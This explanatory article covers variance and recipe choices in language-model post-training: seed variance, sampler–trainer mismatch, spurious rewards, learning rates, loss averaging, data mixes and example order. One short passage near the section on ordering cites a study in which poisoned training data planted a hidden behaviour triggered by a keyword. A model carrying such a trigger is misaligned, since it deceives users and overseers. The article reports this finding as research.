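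Runs can fail outright in reinforcement learning, as they do in SFT. When Chudoba and colleagues trained an image for a 2-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, two of three runs scored 47.3% and 47.6%. The third never learned the answer format and scored 27.4%.

### Does reinforcement learning vary more than SFT?

The feedback between sampling and training is a good reason to expect more variation from reinforcement learning. But many recipes penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, which is a reason to expect less, because it keeps all runs close to the same weights.

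Ma and colleagues write that SFT generally varies less between seeds. Their evidence is Thinker, a method they describe as SFT on examples prepared with a 72-billion-parameter model. Its five runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, against 0.8 for each of the other two methods. With five runs, the 95% intervals for these standard deviations are roughly 0.4 to 2.0 and 0.5 to 2.3, so the difference isn't evidence that Thinker varies less. Thinker was at least as stable as the other methods on all seven benchmarks, which is slightly better evidence, although the same five runs produced all seven results. A more serious problem is that the paper's cost comparison lists a reinforcement learning stage for Thinker after the SFT. If Thinker includes that stage, all three methods use reinforcement learning, and the comparison can't isolate its effect.

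Comparing separate studies doesn't settle the question either. The standard deviations for SFT of large models ranged from about 0.1 to 4.4 points on averaged scores, and most of the reinforcement learning results above fall inside that range. Verma reports about 5 points between seeds for reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, which is near the top of the range. The claim is plausible but untested. A fair test would start SFT and reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, use the same questions, and run at least ten seeds of each.

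### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning systems usually generate answers with fast inference software, such as vLLM, and calculate the updates with separate training software. Both programs load the same weights, but they give the same token slightly different probabilities because of rounding differences.

The basic update rule assumes that the answers came from the model being trained. If they came from a slightly different one, the training is *off-policy*. Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the log-probability of each token is off by about 0.01 in a random direction, the total for a 10,000-token answer will typically be off by about 1, which means the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 2.7.

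*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces many collapses to one or a few tokens in an answer. The sampler could assign such a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer assigned it 0.01. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities typically differed by about 0.001.

The update rule helps explain the effect. Increasing a token's log-probability raises its raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the trainer's probability for that token. This factor is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.99 for one at 1%, so a single token with almost no probability under the trainer can outweigh dozens of likely ones.

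In the *LongCat-Next* runs, the number of answers with an improbable token rose along with gradient size and the model's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens). A bad update probably makes the model less certain, which leads it to produce more improbable tokens, which in turn cause more bad updates. The correlation alone can't establish which change came first.

An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab gives better evidence of cause. It compared three versions of a reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems. In the uncorrected version, the reward crashed partway through training, at about the time the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities spiked. Training went smoothly in the second version, where the update corrected for the gap, and in the third, where the sampler and trainer agreed bit for bit.

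The correction in the second version is called importance weighting. It multiplies each token's contribution by

w = (trainer's probability) / (sampler's probability)

In the *LongCat-Next* example, w = 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, which removes almost all of that token's influence. When the trainer's probability is instead much higher, w can become very large, so many teams cap it. The cap makes training steadier but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

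*LongCat-Next* reports that using strict filters to keep answers with anomalous tokens out of the training data prevented a rise in entropy. Other approaches the team tried only delayed the rise by a few steps.

Another remedy is to reduce the mismatch between the two programs. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, replaced BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. Between 1 and 2, FP16 represents numbers in steps of 1/1024, one-eighth the size of BF16's steps, but it covers a narrower range of magnitudes. Their FP16 runs stayed stable in tests where several BF16 methods collapsed.

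In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) addresses this by recording the sampler's choice of experts and reusing it in the trainer.

The size of the mismatch can also change during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it depends on the optimization as well as the number format, and proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals.

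Compressing the sampler to save memory can make the mismatch much worse. Verma stored a 14-billion-parameter model's attention cache (its record of earlier tokens) in 8 bits. The model's top-ranked token then changed about 40% of the time, and generation was 3% slower. The average gap in log-probability was 7.61 per token, well above the safety limit of 0.05 that Verma had set. Such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the common use of 8-bit caches in ordinary chatbots, so a faulty setup may account for part of it. A quick comparison of the two programs' probabilities before a long run would reveal such a gap, whatever its cause.

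### Gains from meaningless rewards

A rising score doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness and measured the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
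| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Pure chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Training one base model with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but random rewards usually failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. This is recipe sensitivity rather than seed variance, since the result depends on the base model.

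Random rewards should have no effect on average, because good and bad answers are equally likely to earn them. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4% before the rule stops rewarding further increases. For a token at 85%, the cutoff would be 102%, which a probability can't reach. Clipping therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing code, which works well for it, and the share of its answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. When the group removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

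Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. The test was probably in the Qwen model's pretraining data, so almost any training that made its output more consistent could make it produce memorized answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

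Part of a gain can also come from learning the answer format. Chudoba and colleagues report that, before training, one small model scored 21.0% on GSM8K when answers had to follow the requested format, but 63.5% when the scoring program accepted the last number in the text. After training with any of their three methods, the score under the looser rule was between 62.9% and 64.6%. Training made the answers readable to the scoring program but hardly changed how often they were right.

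These explanations are compatible. Clipping explains how a random reward can push a model in a consistent direction, while memorised questions and poor formatting explain why that raised the score so much. To show that its reward works, a team should therefore repeat the training with random rewards on the same base model, and test the real reward on a second model family. Running more seeds would not expose the problem, because every seed could show the same misleading gain.

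### Software changes that look like bad seeds

A software change can make a result fail to reproduce, and it is easy to blame the seed instead. Verma's book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a case that looked like a seed problem, where a score would not reproduce because software the project depended on had changed. The book gives no figures for this case, but other examples in it show how much the software can matter.

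Verma used a small auxiliary model to speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead, and the main model accepted 28.3% of the guesses. With the same two models on a later version of the inference software, it accepted only 0.05%, with no error message. Verma hadn't kept all the original launch settings, so the new version may not be the only cause.

Two evaluations of the same search agent, each using 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. The weights were identical, so the training seed can't explain the 7.7-point gap, and Verma had not found the reason by publication.

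Verma recommends recording the exact versions of the model, inference software and GPU libraries, along with the launch settings and the evaluation script. With that record, a team can start by re-evaluating the old checkpoint, which takes little compute, before repeating any training. If the score has changed by more than the evaluation noise, the cause is the evaluation or its software. If it hasn't, the team still has to rule out changes in the training software before attributing the difference between runs to the seed.

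## Learning rates, loss functions and other settings

Two teams can fine-tune the same base model on the same data and get very different results because they chose different settings. Good settings are hard to find because the best value of one depends on the others.

### What the settings do

The learning rate scales every update. If it is too low, the model has barely changed when training ends, and if it is too high, the updates overshoot or damage what the model learned in pretraining. According to Lambert, SFT rates are typically 10 to 100 times lower than pretraining rates.

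Batch size is the number of examples that contribute to each update. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer updates per pass through the data. With 10,000 examples, one pass gives 625 updates in batches of 16 and 156 in batches of 64. Teams that enlarge the batch therefore often raise the learning rate too, and under the *linear scaling rule* they raise both by the same factor. Lambert uses this rule to explain Olmo 3's high SFT learning rate of 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵. Olmo 3's training code packs several examples into each sequence, so each batch contains more useful text.

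The rule is a weak guide for LoRA. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, planned 1,008 runs across nine Qwen3 and Llama models, four customer datasets and a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The best LoRA learning rate rose by only about 17% for each doubling of the batch size in the smaller Qwen3 models, and didn't rise in the Llama models.

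The number of epochs, or passes through the data, also changes the number of updates, but extra passes repeat the same examples. Lambert and colleagues got their best results with two passes when they fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on an older dataset. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss on held-out examples began to rise after about two passes, while the models got worse at following general instructions. More data lowered the loss, but it still began to rise after about two passes. The BERT runs on the much smaller RTE dataset needed 20 passes to get enough updates.

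In DPO, the coefficient β controls how far training moves the model from the frozen SFT copy. For each pair of responses, let d measure how far the model has shifted toward the preferred one:

d = log[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)]

Here p is a response's probability under the model and p₀ its probability under the frozen copy. The loss is −log σ(βd), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and it pushes d upward with strength

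β × σ(−βd)

At the start, d is 0 and σ is 0.5. The push falls to a fifth of its initial strength when βd reaches about 2.2, which happens at d = 0.22 if β is 10 and at d = 1.1 if β is 2. With a low β, training can therefore move the model further before a pair loses most of its influence.

Tülu 3 uses a length-normalized version of DPO that divides the log-probability ratio for each response by the number of tokens in that response, so its β values can't be compared directly with those of ordinary DPO. A length-normalized β of 5 works like an ordinary β of 0.1 when both responses have 50 tokens, and like 0.01 when both have 500.

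Lambert and colleagues tested this version on an early SFT model that scored 55.7:

| Learning rate | β | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

A team that tuned only β, keeping the first learning rate and three passes, would have picked a β of 15 and gained nothing over the starting model. The best run used the same learning rate with a β of 5, although that combination lowered the score when training lasted three passes. A higher β, a lower learning rate and fewer passes all limit how much training changes the model, so they can partly substitute for one another. Each setting has only one score, so seed variance could reverse the order of the closest results, but it is unlikely to explain a range of 10.5 points.

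### Different models, different rates

The final learning rates for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 were as follows, in millionths:

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Walsh and colleagues report as a key finding that they needed significantly higher learning rates than those in the Llama-based Tülu 3 recipe. The difference is clearest at 7B, where their SFT learning rate is four times that of the 8B Tülu 3 model. Their 13B model uses the same SFT learning rate as the 8B Tülu 3 model.

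Model size doesn't reliably predict the learning rate either. Tülu 3 uses lower rates for its 70B model than for its 8B model at every stage, but the largest OLMo 2 model has the highest DPO rate in its family, ten times that of the 70B Tülu 3 model. Lambert and colleagues lowered the DPO rate for the 70B Tülu 3 model partly because this is common practice with larger models, and then tested a few values.

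Walsh and colleagues tried five DPO rates for the 7B model, from 0.5 to 1 millionths, and chose the highest. When the best value is at the edge of a sweep, an even better one may lie outside it. For SFT at 7B, they report these scores:

| Passes | Learning rate (millionths) | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Sum | 49.97, 49.74 and 49.59 |
| 3 | 4 | Sum | 49.76 |
| 3 | 4 | Mean | 48.25 |
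| 2 | 2 | Mean | 48.18 |

The three runs with identical listed settings span 0.38 points, and the score for the lower learning rate with an extra pass falls within that range, so the sweep gives no reason to prefer either combination. Changing the loss from a sum to a mean made a larger difference of about 1.5 points, with the other listed settings unchanged. The final model's learning rate is unclear. The list of final settings marks 20 millionths, but none of these runs used that rate, and Lambert gives 10 millionths.

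Even for a single model, the best rate can change with the data. Lambert and colleagues tried two preference datasets on the 70B model:

| Learning rate | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The first dataset looks better by 1.6 points at the higher learning rate, while the second looks better by 3.2 points at the lower rate. A data ablation at one fixed learning rate can therefore favour the dataset that suits that rate. These differences are similar in size to the 2.6-point spread between the 70B SFT seeds, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

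### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the best LoRA rate on the Tülu 3 data was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The best LoRA rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often keep their old rate by mistake when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

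O'Neill and colleagues found a larger ratio, about 33. The best LoRA rate was about 10⁻³ for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while the best full fine-tuning rate was near 3 × 10⁻⁵. The two ratios differ by roughly one step in the grid of rates that O'Neill and colleagues tested. Thinking Machines held the rate constant throughout training, while O'Neill and colleagues gradually lowered it. When they tried a constant rate with LoRA, results improved at 10⁻⁴ and worsened at 10⁻³, so the different schedules could explain part of the gap.

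Using one default learning rate for all model sizes would save a lot of searching. A rate of 10⁻³ raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case separately. (A 0.01-nat difference changes the probability of a typical token by about 1%.) The default also worked on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that O'Neill and colleagues had not used to derive it. It was the best rate tested in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size on that model.

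But the margin for error was small. At 3 × 10⁻³, the next rate in the grid, LoRA training did not improve Llama 3.1 8B on any of the 16 combinations. The default also comes from short runs of one pass through 5,000 examples whose answers had already passed the customer's test.

Other LoRA setups need a learning rate below the 10⁻³ default. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), LoRA on Llama 2 7B averaged 66.2% at 5 × 10⁻⁵, 77.6% near 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 61.1% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. Even that last rate, half the default, was far too high.

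One reason such numbers don't transfer is that the learning rate alone doesn't determine how much LoRA changes the model. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA

where A and B are the trained matrices, r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. At the same learning rate, a different α changes the size of the update to the full model. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that the best rate also depends on which of the two matrices starts with random values. If B does and the whole multiplier α/r is 1, the best LoRA rate is close to the full fine-tuning rate for most of the models tested. With A random and the same multiplier, doubling the best rate could make training diverge.

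Comparisons between methods can depend on how well each method's learning rate was tuned. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points at learning rates chosen in advance. A later sweep showed that these rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. Most, and possibly all, of full fine-tuning's apparent advantage came from the choice of rates.

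Comparisons between improved versions of LoRA can also depend on the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tuned several of them separately on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, averaging three runs per setting, and all of them peaked at about 37%. One variant, LoRA-GA, needed a learning rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's. Testing both at one shared rate could have made either look better, depending on the rate chosen.

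### The loss-averaging fault

While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues noticed that SFT models trained with their own code performed worse than models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips. They traced most of the gap to how the widely used Transformers software library averaged the loss.

Suppose a batch contains two examples, one with 10 tokens and a total loss of 20, the other with 90 tokens and a total loss of 90. If the software processes them together, it averages over all the tokens:

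(20 + 90)/(10 + 90) = 1.1

If the batch doesn't fit in memory, the software can process the examples separately and combine the results before updating the weights, a technique called *gradient accumulation*. The library averaged each example first and then took the average of the two results:

(20/10 + 90/90)/2 = 1.5

The second calculation gives each example half of the total weight, so a token in the short example counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. Splitting a batch to save memory shifted weight toward short answers without warning, when it should have left the training objective unchanged. Splitting a batch across several GPUs caused a similar problem. Two teams with the same data, seed and stated batch size could train toward different objectives because one had less memory and had to split its batches.

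Lambert and colleagues fixed the fault by summing the token losses instead of averaging them. The total in the example is then 110 however the software divides the batch, and every token has equal weight. Because a sum is much larger than a mean, they also had to adjust the learning rate. They tested the fix by fine-tuning Llama 3.0 with both kinds of loss at several learning rates. The summed loss with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best results, and they used that rate for SFT of the 8B Tülu 3 model.

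Giving each example equal weight can be a legitimate choice. In reinforcement learning, the standard form of GRPO does this by dividing each answer's loss by its length, so a token in a wrong 90-token answer gets one-ninth of the penalty of a token in an equally wrong 10-token answer. Lambert warns that such length effects can push a model toward overlong reasoning or away from methods that need more tokens, depending on the direction of the bias. Dividing the summed loss by either the total number of tokens in the batch or a fixed maximum length avoids this imbalance. Gradient accumulation can change the weighting here too.

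### Chat templates and other details

A chat template is the pattern of markers that tells the model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on an early version of the Tülu 3 data with five templates:

| Template | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tülu, with an end-of-text marker in place of the final line break | 53.0 |
| Zephyr | 52.9 |
| Tülu 3, with no final line break | 52.8 |
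| Tülu 2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3 | 51.6 |

The top four scores are within 0.4 points of each other, so their order may be due to chance. The Llama 3 template scored a point below the next lowest. This gap is about as large as the 8B SFT model's loss when the team removed the WildChat data, and several times the spread between the final 8B seeds. The team chose the third template because the top-scoring one could have caused inconsistent output in later training stages.

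In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, Olmo 3 team member learnycurve calls the format of the final answer a major source of odd evaluation scores and recommends training on the format the tests require. Matching the format was especially important when the team applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which struggles to follow formatting instructions.

Reinforcement learning adds many implementation details that a short description of a recipe leaves out. In 2024, Huang and colleagues studied these details in reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method in which a model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. Lambert and colleagues adapted several of them for the stage of Tülu 3's training that used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

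One setting Lambert and colleagues varied was the starting point for the *value model*, a second network that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reinforces answers that do better than predicted, so poor predictions lead to poor updates. They tried starting the value model from the DPO model and from a reward model, which they had trained to score answers. Starting from the reward model gave higher scores on GSM8K and on average.

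They also deducted 10 points, the same amount a correct answer earned, for any answer that reached the length limit without finishing. They reshuffled the prompts between passes, which mattered because some experiments went through the same 7,473 problems about 13 times. Lambert notes that popular open-source tools differ widely in such details. Two teams that both report using PPO may therefore be running noticeably different algorithms.

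### What the search costs

Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs. The final runs for the 70B Tülu 3 model cost about $14,600, so by that estimate developing its recipe cost roughly $150,000 to $1.5 million.

Teams continue to search for good settings even after they have settled on their data and methods. Lambert quotes the Olmo 3 team's account of training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That is 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with about $18,000 for a single rate. Evaluating, merging and checking the resulting models took about 12 more hours.

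Sweeps of long reinforcement learning runs cost even more. The Olmo 3 team later continued its best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to about $226,000. Trying four learning rates at that length would have cost about $900,000.

Testing every combination of settings is too expensive even for a small model. Five values each for learning rate, batch size, number of passes and β would make 625 combinations. DPO took 80 GPU-hours for the 8B Tülu 3 model, so at that rate running each combination once would cost about $100,000. A team might also have to repeat the search whenever the data changed.

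For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, then a narrower sweep around the best ones, and finally several seeds for the best few settings. Walsh and colleagues took a similar approach with the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models, using one seed during the search and up to four with the final settings. Searching with one seed saves compute, but a team can discard a good setting because of a single unlucky run.

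## The training data: what goes into the mix and in what order

A team also has to choose the training data, which involves more decisions than choosing the settings. The SFT dataset for Tülu 3 combines 19 sources, and Lambert and colleagues had to decide how many examples to take from each.

### Building the Tülu 3 mix

The Tülu 3 team first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the data for an earlier model, Tülu 2, to find the skills where it trailed the best models. For each weak skill, they gathered public datasets or had GPT-4o write new prompts, then tested different mixes on that skill, ignoring all other tests. The best score was a rough upper limit for that skill. They then merged the specialised mixes and kept adding, removing and shrinking sources to bring the combined model closer to those limits.

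| Kind of data | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Programming | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% |

The shares don't reflect how much data was available. OpenMathInstruct 2 has almost 22 million examples, which would have dominated the mix, so the team took 50,000 of them. The team also repeated 24 prompts with handwritten answers ten times each.

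Lambert and colleagues also changed the mix by removing training prompts that overlap with the benchmarks. They counted a test question as matched if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token sequences that also occur in a single training prompt. This removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset. Average scores dropped slightly afterward, so a team that judged data only by benchmark scores would have kept the contaminated examples.

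With the mix settled, they removed one group of data at a time and retrained the 8B model:

| Removed | Average score | Largest drop on one test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.1 | – |
| WildChat | 58.9 | AlpacaEval, 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | IFEval, 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | GSM8K, 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety | 58.0 | Safety, 93.1 to 74.7 |

All four averages fall by far more than the 0.13-point standard deviation between 8B seeds. The persona data is a set of prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of invented people, such as a machine learning researcher. Removing it lowered the average by 1.5 points, and the whole drop came from IFEval. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K also fell without this data, but their table shows it rising from 76.2 to 76.8.

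Removing a source usually shortens training as well. Without the mathematics data, two passes take about 9,500 updates instead of 14,700. Smaller samples of the full mix also gave lower average scores, so part of each drop may come from having less data overall. Replacing the removed examples with more from the other sources would separate the effect of losing a source from the effect of having less data.

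The choice of base model can matter more than the data mix. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 on MATH, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, scored 31.5. That 17.9-point gap is more than twice the number of points Llama lost when the team removed all the mathematics data.

### Adding sources one at a time

To test data sources for the Olmo 3 reasoning model with less compute, Ettinger and colleagues started from a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. A model trained on the base mix alone averaged 39.2 over nine tests. Adding precise-instruction data raised the average to 45.9, and the Synthetic-2 dataset raised it to 47.3. These trials used an OLMo 2 checkpoint, so the results might not carry over fully to Olmo 3.

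One paper found that each dataset generally helped on at least one test, and its final mix includes some of every dataset tried. A useless dataset could easily meet that standard. If it had an independent, even chance of raising each of nine scores, it would raise at least one 99.8% of the time.

One of the code datasets, from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, barely met it. Replacing the base mix's code with this dataset lowered eight of the nine scores, including both programming tests. The GPQA score rose by 2.0 points, but two equally good models often differ by that much on GPQA. The final mix still contains 113,777 Nemotron code examples. They may be useful in the larger mix, but the trial provides no evidence that they are.

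Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO works best when training stops early. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until the model had seen about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then leveled off or fell. AIME 2024 scores were still improving when the other two began to fall. Since no stopping point suited every skill, the team treated the number of pairs as a hyperparameter and tuned it along with the learning rate.

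Lambert and colleagues had instead reported gains from adding more unique prompts, and their final 8B preference mix has 271,409 pairs. The two teams built their pairs differently, which may explain the disagreement. Ettinger and colleagues mostly paired a response from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, with one from a very weak model in the same family. Further SFT on the strong model's reasoning made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO that paired the same responses with bad ones improved it, so a dataset's value also depends on the training method.

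### Fourteen preference mixes

Lambert and colleagues list 14 preference mixes for the 8B Tülu 3 model, with average scores from 60.54 to 62.27. The second-best mix scored 61.99, 0.28 points below the best.

The best comparison for the gap between the top two mixes would be the spread among DPO runs that differ only in seed, but the closest available figure is the standard deviation of 0.13 points for the five 8B SFT runs. By that figure, two single runs must differ by 0.36 points (2.77 standard deviations) to pass the usual 5% test, and the top two mixes differ by less than that.

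The figure of 0.13 is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.37, and the conclusion depends heavily on where in that interval the true value lies:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Gap needed | Mixes that the top one beats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 13 of 13 |
| 0.13 | 0.36 | 12 of 13 |
| 0.37 | 1.02 | 5 of 13 |

A bigger problem is that the seed runs are from SFT, not DPO. DPO uses one-tenth of SFT's learning rate and about 2,100 updates, so its runs may differ less from one another. But DPO scores also changed by more than 10 points when the team varied β, the learning rate and the number of passes, so DPO may be more sensitive to small disturbances than SFT.

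Some of the mixes probably differ in quality. If all 14 were equally good, the expected range from best to worst would be about 3.4 standard deviations, or 0.44 points with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual range is 1.73 points, so the standard deviation would have to be about 0.5 for chance alone to explain it. Dropping the five weakest mixes is reasonable unless DPO is much noisier than SFT. The table doesn't provide enough evidence to rank the top few, and the best mix's score is probably a little too high because it was picked as the highest of 14.

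The team's final choice doesn't depend on such a ranking. The final 8B mix has the same sources as the second-placed mix, which is the top mix plus persona data for precise instructions. Lambert and colleagues included that data because it raised the IFEval score, and they accepted a slightly lower average. Similarly, five judge models for the preference pairs led to averages between 56.6 and 57.3, and the team chose GPT-4o partly for its price and speed.

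To tell which of the top two by average score is better, the team would need about five runs of each, assuming a standard deviation of 0.13 and a true gap of 0.28. At 80 GPU-hours per run and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1,600.

### Effects that don't add up

The preference mixes suggest that a source's effect depends on the rest of the mix, so gains from sources tested separately may not add up. Adding WildChat prompts that the SFT stage hadn't used raised one mix from 61.59 to 61.76, but adding the same prompts to the top mix lowered it from 62.27 to 61.55. The two effects differ by 0.89 points, which is 3.4 standard errors if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.13, but 1.2 if it is 0.37.

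Sources can also substitute for one another. The persona datasets supply about two-thirds of Tülu 3's mathematics examples. Removing all the persona data lowered MATH by only 1.4 points and slightly raised GSM8K, while removing all the mathematics data lowered MATH by 8.0 points and GSM8K by 12.1. The remaining third of the mathematics examples was apparently almost enough to maintain both scores. If two sources cover the same skill, removing either one may do no harm, and a team could wrongly conclude that it needs neither.

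Adding more data for a skill can make a model worse at it. When Ettinger and colleagues raised the share of programming prompts in their preference data, programming scores fell. They point out that a prompt's subject doesn't determine what the model learns from the contrast between its two responses. For Tülu 3, persona preference data for mathematics and programming also didn't improve scores on the tests it was meant for.

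In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared the Tülu 3 SFT mix with SmolTalk, a mix of about a million examples designed for small conversational models. They used a language model to label every example by task and quality. About 95% of the Tülu 3 conversations have a single question and answer, while 70% of those in SmolTalk have several turns. They then selected highly rated examples from both to make TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than the Tülu 3 mix.

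Their first attempt took a sample of about 100,000 examples from each source and kept only the best-rated ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on IFEval and HumanEval when trained on the resulting mix than when trained on either sample, although on HumanEval it was only three problems behind the Tülu 3 sample. The filter had thinned out some kinds of task, such as information seeking. Adding back about 3,000 examples from those categories gained four HumanEval problems and 2.8 points on GSM8K. IFEval fell slightly further, from 64.4 to 63.9, even though one aim was to restore instruction-following.

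The full-size mixes gave these average scores:

| Base model | Tülu 3 mix | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |

TuluTalk leads the runner-up by between 0.23 and 0.49 points. With one score for each combination, none of these leads is convincing alone, and in the small trial on Llama, SmolTalk beat the revised mix, 48.88 to 48.55. TuluTalk's first place on all five base models is better evidence, since it would have only a one in 243 chance of happening if the three mixes were equally good. But the group developed its selection rules on the first two models, and for the other three alone the chance is one in 27. The Tülu 3 mix beats SmolTalk on both Qwen models but loses on the other three,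 so the ranking of the two original mixes depends on the base model.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of interaction between training data. Adding clean, contrasting data strengthened the effect of poisoned data, raising the rate of a hidden behaviour from 0% to 72% when a prompt contained a trigger word.

### Why position matters

Most SFT recipes shuffle their examples at random. If a team chooses the order deliberately, that order is part of the recipe. The team can train in phases, with one kind of data after another, or use a *curriculum*, which arranges examples by a rule such as easy to hard.

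Late examples can affect the final model more than early ones because each update partly overwrites those before it. In the one-weight model of how runs diverge, each step multiplies an existing shift in the weight by (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If ηh is 0.01, a shift made 100 steps before the end of training shrinks to 37% of its original size, and one made 500 steps before shrinks to less than 1%.

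The learning-rate schedule changes this. Many recipes, including Tülu 3's, lower the rate steadily during training, so late examples have less to overwrite them but also make smaller updates. An example's weight in the final model is roughly

η at its own step × exp(−h × sum of all later learning rates)

For 1,000 steps with a peak ηh of 0.01, this gives the following weights, where 1 is a fresh update at the peak rate:

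| Position in the run | Constant rate | Rate falling steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| Halfway | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 68% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| End | 1.00 | 0 |

When the learning rate falls during a run, examples about two-thirds of the way through affect the final model most, and the last ones have little effect. But in directions where the loss is nearly flat, later updates overwrite little, and the early examples have the most effect because the learning rate was highest then. A new training phase usually restarts the learning rate schedule, so its data can change the model more than data at the end of a single run could.

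AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, also gives earlier examples more weight within a given window of training steps. It averages recent gradients, so each gradient affects many steps. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates that by the end of a 16-step window, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 and the last only 0.100, because most of the last gradient's effect is still to come.

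This memory also makes order matter more at low learning rates than it does with plain gradient descent. Halving the rate cuts the effect of reordering a short window to about a quarter with plain gradient descent, but only to about half with AdamW. Sweeney's measurements on two models with about a billion parameters roughly matched both predictions.

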